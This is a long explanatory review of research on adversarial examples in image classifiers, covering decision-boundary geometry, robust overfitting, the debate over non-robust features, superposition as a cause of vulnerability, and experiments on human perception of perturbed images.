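For a small universal perturbation to work, the boundaries near different images must face in similar directions. If they faced in unrelated directions, the perturbation would need to be about as long as random noise that fools the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that length to be ten times the length they used. On CaffeNet, an older photograph classifier, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same L2 length changed only 10%.

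"Universal adversarial perturbations" also measured which way the decision boundary faces near different images. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows the boundary's orientation there. Across many images, a small set of directions accounted for most of these perturbations. A random mixture of the top 100 directions changed nearly 38% of CaffeNet's labels on images not used to find those directions. CaffeNet's inputs have well over 100,000 dimensions, so 100 directions cover a tiny part of the space.

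A linear classifier with two classes is the extreme case, since its boundary faces the same way everywhere. The boundaries of deep networks are less regular. Five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, built by going through the photographs in different orders, were almost perpendicular to one another. Training one network on universal perturbations only reduced the share of labels that a new perturbation could change from 94% to 76%, and further rounds brought no improvement. So the vulnerable directions are few compared with the whole space, but there are too many to remove one by one.

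Different networks partly share these directions. A universal perturbation made for one of the six networks changed between 39% and 74% of the labels on each of the others. This overlap supports the linear explanation's account of transfer, in which networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, but it doesn't explain why those directions are vulnerable.

### Directions that carry information about the label

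Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, looked for the reason in the training data. They restricted DeepFool to moving each image in chosen directions, which gave a separate distance to the boundary for each set of directions. An attack with a fixed budget, such as projected gradient descent, would not have measured these distances.

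One experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. A ten-layer network learned to classify new points perfectly and became almost entirely insensitive to the noise. Its decision boundary was typically 2.5 away from a data point along the informative direction, 12.4 away when the attack could use all 99 noise directions together, and 102 away when it could use only three random noise directions.

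Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted directions by frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close to the images in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, it was about equally close in both.

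Two experiments tested whether this pattern came from the design of the networks. First, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies along with the information, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. Second, they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10's training images. A network trained on these filtered images had a distant boundary in the high frequencies, yet its accuracy on the original test images was only about three percentage points lower than usual. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were only 27% accurate on filtered images, because they depended on the fine detail.

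These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the data and the boundary changed as a result. They are also relevant to Tanay and Griffin's theory of boundary tilting. The filtered images don't vary at all in the high frequencies, so a network could have tilted its boundary in those directions without making any extra training errors, but it didn't. Low variance alone therefore doesn't bring the boundary close. The direction must also be useful in training, either because it contains real information about the label or because using it removes training errors, as in Tanay and Griffin's noise experiment.

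Boundaries are also sensitive to small changes in the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 of a CIFAR-10 network's training images with adversarial versions and trained the network a little more. Its accuracy stayed at 90%. Near those 100 images, the boundary moved much further away in the direction of the original attack, while near 1,000 unaltered images it moved far less. Adversarial training makes this kind of replacement across the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were mostly low-frequency, but the boundary moved away most in high-frequency directions.

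### Fifty directions around each image

A single nearby point on the boundary could be the tip of a narrow spike or the edge of an isolated pocket. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring the boundary in many directions around the same image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then tried random mixtures of these directions to see whether the boundary was also close between them.

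The decision boundary was usually still nearby. Its distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and in an ordinary network even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. If the boundary had spikes or pockets, the distance would have jumped suddenly. These measurements are a useful addition because earlier evidence against the pockets theory, such as the success of one-step attacks, was mostly indirect.

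The measurements have two limitations. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available, so the boundary may still be far away in most of the others, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' results would suggest. Paiton and colleagues also counted only mixtures that reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range, which could be as few as 40% for the ordinary network. Leaving out the rest probably makes the boundary look closer than it is in directions between the measured ones.

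Adversarial training pushed the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. The perturbations became visible at around the twentieth direction. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or its test accuracy did. This is evidence against the idea that a network can become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors.

Test accuracy seems to be related to the boundary's total size. Burfitt and colleagues estimated this size by choosing random points and using a short-range attack to count how many lay close to the boundary. A larger or more convoluted boundary has more points near it. Among convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the more accurate ones had smaller boundaries on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. Among fully connected networks, the relationship varied between datasets,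 so boundary size is not yet a general test for overfitting.

### Have researchers overfitted the test set?

A whole research field can overfit to a test set. Thousands of researchers test their models on the same public images and publish the ones that score best, so the best scores may partly reflect accidents of those images. Testing the models on new images is an imperfect check, because the new images may be harder or easier than the old ones. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) introduces a check that needs only the original test set.

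Their attack shifts a photograph by up to five pixels in each direction. If the model classifies the photograph correctly, the attack replaces it with the shifted version that the model misclassifies most confidently, if there is one. It leaves photographs that the model already misclassifies unchanged. Because the attack raises the error rate, the researchers weight each error by 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of shifted versions that the attack would have turned into the same image.

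Suppose a photograph has five shifted versions, each equally likely to be in the test set, and the model misclassifies only one of them. Its expected error rate is then 1/5. The attack replaces any of the five with the misclassified version, so it always produces an error, but each error has a weight of 1/5 and the expected error rate is still 1/5. Now suppose researchers have tuned the model until it classifies the version in the test set correctly. The ordinary error rate for this photograph is zero, but the weighted rate is still 1/5. A large gap between the two rates is therefore a sign of overfitting.

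Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the method on all 1,271,167 ImageNet images used to train the network VGG16, and detected with 99.9994% confidence that the network depended on them. On the test set, they found no evidence of dependence, with a p-value of 0.96, whereas a value near zero would have indicated overfitting. They also trained another network, ResNet-50, 120 times and combined the results, which gave a p-value of 1.

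This is only weak evidence that ImageNet's test set is still reliable. The method also failed to detect overfitting to the training images when the researchers used a sample of them about as large as the test set. They acknowledge that the test set may be too small for the method to work. They add that such a large test set is hard to overfit by hand, and that high training costs had limited the number of designs people tried. The method also assumes that a shifted photograph is as likely to appear as the original, so it can't be used on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the objects are centred.

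### Overfitting in adversarial training

Ordinary deep networks overfit surprisingly little. Engineers often train them until they make no errors on the training set, and accuracy on new images usually doesn't suffer. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point, further adversarial training continued to reduce errors on attacked training images but increased errors on attacked test images. The table gives the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) at its lowest point and at the end of training. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

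| Dataset | L∞ budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust test error was lowest shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. More gradual cuts didn't prevent the overfitting and made the best result worse. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a robust model released by other researchers, and its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

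The simplest remedy is to stop training early, and how well this works calls into question much of the reported progress on defences. TRADES, a more elaborate form of adversarial training, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which the field regarded as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues trained the same kind of network with plain adversarial training, stopped early, and got 42.3% under the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, so most of its apparent advantage had come from when its developers stopped training.

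Using the test set to choose when to stop training is a way to overfit it, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for that choice. With a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they got using the test set. The measured errors also depend on the attack. A slightly stronger version of projected gradient descent raised the 42.3% error to 43.2%.

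Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than stopping early. When the smaller network was trained to the end, penalising large weights gave a robust error of 55.2%, and hiding random patches of the training images gave 48.8%. The first result weakens Tanay and Griffin's hope that better regularisation would fix the problem, at least for this simple form of regularisation. Of the remedies tried, only more data made a clear difference. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and, with early stopping, reached 40.2%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more examples. Wider networks also reached a lower robust error, consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, although networks of every width lost some robustness when trained to the end.

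## Experiments on the features networks learn

Decision boundaries tend to lie close to images in directions that help to predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued from this sensitivity that standard attacks work by changing patterns that people can't see but that help to classify new photographs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

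Alternatively, adversarial examples might exploit "bugs", faults in a particular classifier that are unrelated to how the classes differ. Better training might then remove these faults. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network with no bugs could still be easy to fool.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure two things:

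usefulness = average of y · f(x),

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach within the budget.

A non-robust feature has positive usefulness, but an attacker can push that usefulness below zero. Suppose one feature has a usefulness of 0.5 and the attacker can shift it by 0.8 on every image. Its robust usefulness is −0.3, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average. Another feature has a usefulness of 0.4, but the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.3. Ordinary training favours the feature with a usefulness of 0.5.

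They worked out the consequences for two normally distributed classes centred at μ and −μ. Suppose μ is 1 in one direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.1 in another, where the standard deviation is 0.05. The second direction is more informative because its class centres lie two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. The best classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40. It classifies 98.7% of new points correctly, but a shift of 0.125 can move a point from the centre of its class to the boundary.

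Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training with an L2 budget leaves the means unchanged but makes the classifier behave as if the data were noisier. It replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.85. The distance from the class centre to the boundary rises from 0.125 to 0.77, while clean accuracy falls to about 86%. This trade-off isn't universal. The paper also describes data on which adversarial training finds a boundary that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, while ordinary training finds one that is only accurate.

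This is boundary tilting that comes from real information and not from overfitting, so it would recur in networks trained on different images.

### Removing the non-robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They made a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Adversarially train a network, and treat the activity in its last layer before the output as a list of robust features.
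2. For each training image x, pick a starting image at random, without regard to x's label.
3. Adjust the starting image's pixels by gradient descent until the network's last layer responds to it almost as it does to x.
4. Give the result x's label.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the starting image at random, so patterns left over from it shouldn't predict the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should. They then trained a new network on these images without any attacks. It had good accuracy on the original test images and kept much of it under attack.

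As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The new images looked mostly like their random starting images, yet a network trained on them still classified ordinary test images well, though it had almost no robustness. The results also held when the new network had a different design from the one used to make the images, so training on the images didn't simply copy one network's parameters into another.

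The experiment is good evidence that the training data affect robustness, because the training method stayed the same. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that it refutes any claim that a standard ingredient of deep learning makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. It is less useful as a defence, because someone must first train a robust network to make the images. It also assumes that adjusting the robust features leaves all the others unchanged, which the researchers could not check directly.

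### Learning from wrong labels

For their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and made training sets in which only non-robust features should point to the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as the target.
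4. Relabel the image as the target class.
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, less than a third of the length of a perturbation that changes every number by 8/255. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

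| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is lower than the random-label result but more convincing. Suppose the rule turns cats into deer, so every cat in the training set has a faint perturbation towards "deer" and the label "deer". A network can fit these images by learning that things that look like cats are labelled deer, but it will then classify ordinary cats as deer and fail the test. It can also fit them by learning that the faint pattern means deer, and it will then pass the test only if ordinary photographs of deer contain the same pattern.

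A network that learned only the visible objects would score close to zero, so the new network's 43.7% accuracy is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns found in ordinary photographs. If the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned the quirk and, as Engstrom and colleagues argue, should not have generalised to unaltered images.

The same idea predicts which networks an attack will transfer to. Ilyas and colleagues made a fixed-rule training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other network designs on it. For the designs that scored better on ordinary test images after this training, normally trained versions were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the pattern is what we'd expect if transfer depends on learning the same features.

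### Leakage and genuine bugs

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments on the paper in August 2019. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), showed that part of the random-label result has a less surprising explanation. A perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the target class, and a new network may learn from that shift.

Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes any relationship between the feature and the new label. The attack then moves the feature 0.1 towards the new label, which creates a weak but usable correlation. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

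The fixed-rule training set avoids this problem. Every cat in it is labeled "dog", and the attack only reduces the feature from 1 to 0.9. On ordinary images, the feature still strongly indicates the wrong label, so learning from it lowers the test score. Engstrom and colleagues designed the fixed-rule version partly for this reason, and its result is the better one to cite.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made a more fundamental objection by constructing adversarial examples that contain no useful features of the target class. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. A new network could learn from the blue. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks f₁ to f₁₀ from different random starting points and searched for a perturbation that minimises

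L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the correct one. The perturbation has to fool f while the other ten networks go on giving the right answer. He then tested it on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-rule experiment, relabelling each CIFAR-10 image as the next class in the list.

| Budget | Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
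|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are worse than guessing because these networks learned to match the visible objects with their shifted labels. With the L∞ budget, the networks labeled ordinary test images as the next class in the list 75.9% of the time.

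The results show that an ordinary network has both kinds of vulnerability. However, the relabelling test is somewhat biased against his perturbations, because the extra term rewards changes that make the ten networks more confident in the original class. It may therefore add features of that class as well as remove features of the target. The transfer results are clearer evidence, since a perturbation that fools one network and almost no others must depend on something specific to that network.

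Even the ordinary L∞ attack gave a weaker result in Nakkiran's experiments than in the original paper. Networks trained on its images predicted the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct one 23.7%, so they relied more on the visible object than on the perturbation. With the L2 budget, they predicted the correct label more often, 33.2% of the time compared with 27.3% for the shifted one. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained on their fixed-rule images also relied more on the non-robust features. Which features networks rely on more evidently depends on the kind of attack and its budget.

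### A vulnerable network without non-robust features

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from random pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Yet when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost any test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

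The vulnerability here comes from fitting the wrong labels, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with half-black and half-white images. This is also consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's argument that fitting noise makes a function steep. Standard networks trained on this dataset do not become vulnerable without the label noise or the overfitting.

He also called the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature, one can invent another function that agrees with it on all real images but changes abruptly on images very close to them. That function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset contains non-robust features by definition. Engstrom and colleagues accept a related criticism, that one can make a "non-robust feature" by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one, in which case an attack would flip only the useless part.

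They reply that such an artificial feature could not produce the fixed-rule result. The useful part of the feature would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn the wrong association and fail on ordinary images. This is a good defence of the experiment, but in making it they concede that the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition can express.

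In reply to Nakkiran's main objection, Engstrom and colleagues say they meant only that some adversarial examples would remain after bugs were fixed, not that all of them come from useful features. The title of the original paper made a stronger claim. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, in which the perturbations that transfer are the ones that contain useful features. His perturbations neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, and his training set fell on the same trend line when they added it to their comparison of network designs.

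Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one through its mistakes, a process called distillation. He showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own hypothesis. If a mediocre classifier labels a horse on grass as a frog because the picture is green, a new network trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs, which will help it recognise real frogs. Copying can improve accuracy on ordinary images only if the copied features are useful there. Wallace's experiments do weaken one popular reading of the result, because they show that networks can learn from wrong labels without any invisible features.

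More direct evidence for features people cannot see came from an experiment that Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer cited in their comment. Researchers trained networks on only the high-frequency components of images. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the networks could classify the images from this fine detail, although the images look meaningless to people. The experiment involved no attack, so neither leakage nor distillation can explain the result. But all these experiments used classifiers trained on labelled images, and a pattern that is useful to them may be much less useful to a network that learns differently.

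Nakkiran observed that the relabelling result also suggests a way to attack training data. An attacker could leave every label correct and perturb each image towards the next class. A picture of a cat would carry the faint pattern for deer and the label "cat", so the network would learn to associate that pattern with "cat". By symmetry with the relabelling result, the trained network would give the shifted label, such as "cat" for a deer, to 43.7% of ordinary test images. Someone checking the training set would see normal pictures with correct labels.

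### Superposition and interference

Non-robust features are properties of the data. Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features, and would apply even if every one of them were robust. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often model the activity h in a layer as a sum of feature directions,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M,

where each v is a direction of length 1 and each a is the strength of a feature. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. This is a common situation. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer with 512 dimensions.

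To read feature j, the network measures how far h extends along vⱼ. It gets

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one image, and the network can learn a threshold that filters out small values.

Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the network ignores readings below 0.3. An ordinary image might contain two of the 50 at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the reading and has no effect. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Changing the target feature adds 0.1, and changing the other 50 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The reading rises to 0.6, twice the threshold. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up, but here the overlaps between features determine which changes matter.

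In a 2022 report on small artificial networks, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as superposition developed, those networks became more than three times as vulnerable.

### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. Their networks compress a list of 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct the list. The researchers controlled superposition by varying how often features were present in the data. When every feature is present in every input, the network performs best by representing a few features well and dropping the rest. When most features are absent most of the time, features rarely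 interfere with each other, and the network represents more of them.

They trained 30 networks, with the share of features present ranging from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 when they used Elhage and colleagues' attack. With their own gradient attack, however, vulnerability dipped sharply when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

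To test the effect in the other direction, Gorton and Lewis trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given level of sparsity. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the total, which would also explain the dip.

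In these artificial networks, superposition and robustness affect each other. The evidence that superposition affects robustness has a weakness, because Gorton and Lewis changed superposition by changing the data, so the networks were attacked on different kinds of input. They argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is. The adversarial training results support them, since there they could compare networks trained on the same kind of data.

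For real image networks, they could test only how robustness affects superposition, because no one knows the true list of features in a ResNet18 and they had no way to set its level of superposition. They took ResNet18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets, and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Its reconstructions should be worse when the layer contains more overlapping features. The reconstructions were consistently better for the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks had less superposition.

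Adversarial examples also activated more dictionary directions than clean images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that attacks exploit interference. But the fast gradient sign method raised the average only to 128, and describing any unusual input may take more directions.

Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and adversarial training could make a layer easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of any such reason, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested the possible confounds. They also describe work by Leonard Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's directions. By that measure, adversarial training can increase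 the number of features, particularly when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity. The two methods may measure different things, so the evidence from real networks is much weaker than the evidence from artificial ones.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used the overlaps to predict individual attacks. In their artificial task, each input contains separate evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and computes a score for each class. Because the labeling rule is known, the researchers could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the correct label.

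If W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c, the gap between the scores of classes b and a changes by (w_b − w_a) · Wδ. For a fixed L2 length, the perturbation that increases this gap the most is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_b − w_a).

A network could, for example, store four classes in two dimensions, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). An input with evidence of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four classes becomes the point (0.5, 0.3), and the network correctly chooses class 1. According to the formula, an attacker who wants class 2 should raise the evidence for classes 2 and 3 and lower it for classes 1 and 4, all by the same amount. Changing each by 0.06 gives 0.54, 0.46, 0.16 and 0.04. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network chooses class 2 because the compressed point is now (0.38, 0.42), with evidence for class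 3 cancelling evidence for class 1. The same perturbation would have failed if the network had four dimensions, one for each class.

Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But Shi and colleagues point out that the formula holds for any network of this linear form, so the agreement doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

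Removing the compression gave stronger evidence. When the network had one dimension per class, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily reduced robust accuracy. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the network's evidence for that class.

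The geometry also predicts whether attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to store seven classes in two dimensions and varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together. With no correlations, each network arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised the transfer rate to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

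They then tested vision transformers, a type of image network, after inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the change in the scores of the classes not directly involved with the change predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The two-dimensional CIFAR-10 network, for which the predictions were best, was too inaccurate to be useful. Its clean accuracy was only 58.7%, against 89.3% with ten dimensions.

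The effect doesn't require a narrow layer. In a transformer without one, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of effective dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation measures how well the overlaps predict the shape of an attack, not how easy the attack is, so this result casts some doubt on the hope that regularisation will make networks robust but doesn't refute it.

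Shi and colleagues also report that the robustness of the CIFAR-10 transformers stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. So giving every class its own dimension in the final layer eliminated attacks in the artificial task but left real image networks easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers could still make these networks vulnerable, but the experiments didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and they say it may be a minor cause in networks with plenty of capacity.

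### Separating data from representation

The two accounts are compatible, and each alone explains the vulnerability in an artificial example. The classifier for the two normal clouds is vulnerable even though it has a separate weight for every input and no superposition. Stevinson and colleagues' networks have adversarial examples when compressed, but none at full width on the same task. The causes can also act together, because correlations in the data help determine which features overlap.

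The best-known results are therefore poor tests of whether adversarial examples come from non-robust features or from overlap between features. Adversarial examples would transfer between networks that share non-robust features, but also between networks whose features overlap in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for the relabelling experiment, in which a perturbation contains small amounts of many useful features that interfere with the target, and a new network can learn from those.

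The accounts disagree about what would happen if a network kept the same features but stored them without overlap. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by the data and the perturbation budget alone, so any network that relied on it would remain vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be robust in one network and non-robust in another, depending on how each network stores it.

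To test whether adversarial vulnerability comes mainly from the data or from how networks represent features, researchers would need to train networks on the same photographs, reduce the overlap between features in some of them, and compare their robust accuracy. The networks would have to use the same features and have the same clean accuracy, so making some of them wider would not be enough, because a wider network may learn different features. If the vulnerability remained, the data would be the main cause, and if it disappeared, the representation would be. At present this experiment is feasible only with artificial data, where researchers know all the features and can control both their robustness and the amount of compression.

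A more practical test could use the robustified CIFAR-10 images, which are public. Networks become more robust when trained on them in the ordinary way, so researchers could measure whether superposition also falls. If it didn't, removing non-robust features would be enough by itself to explain the added robustness. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the new images also contain fewer useful features to store. The test would need a reliable measure of superposition in real networks, and the two tried so far give conflicting results about the effect of adversarial training.

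## Comparisons with human and animal vision

To test whether the patterns networks use also affect human perception, researchers have shown people images designed to fool a network. If people and networks recognise objects in the same way, a perturbation that changes a network's label from "cat" to "dog" should also make the picture look at least slightly more like a dog to a person.

Such a test can mislead in both directions. People may ignore a perturbation only because their eyes can't resolve it. The perturbation in the panda picture is smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file can't store it. People may also make more mistakes on a perturbed image only because it is a worse picture, without becoming more likely to choose the attacker's class.

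### Images shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because such perturbations transfer better to new networks. They also added a blurring step that imitates the eye's poor resolution away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the common L∞ limit of 8. The changes were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

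Participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupted visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at this speed even on clean images, so even a small effect can change the error rate. The short exposure also limits feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones, and the networks in the study have no such feedback.

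As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the image. It changed the answers of two test networks on at most 1.5% of images, while the unflipped version fooled them on 57% to 89%.

People also made more errors with the unflipped version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by many of the same researchers, reported that the difference was between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 participants were less accurate on the unflipped version than on the flipped one.

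In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance. This is better evidence than the extra errors that people and models respond similarly to the perturbation, because simply degrading the image of an aeroplane would give participants no reason to prefer "dog".

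Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the unflipped perturbations may hide parts of the animal that people need to see, which could explain some of the extra errors. When they gave 50 other people unlimited time with the cat and dog images, the error rate was still 13.5% with the unflipped perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why people do so much better with more time. Feedback within the brain may make human vision robust, or human vision may have its own adversarial examples that attacks on networks without feedback can't find. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

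### Small changes without a time limit

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, much closer to those in ordinary attack research. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't decide the answer. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. The table shows how far their preference for the version the networks favoured exceeded 50%, averaged over the four budgets.

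| The two versions | Preference above 50% (95% confidence interval) | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to be more cat-like, or less | 3 to 5 points | The attack may just sharpen or blur the cat |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | The unflipped version looks more distorted |
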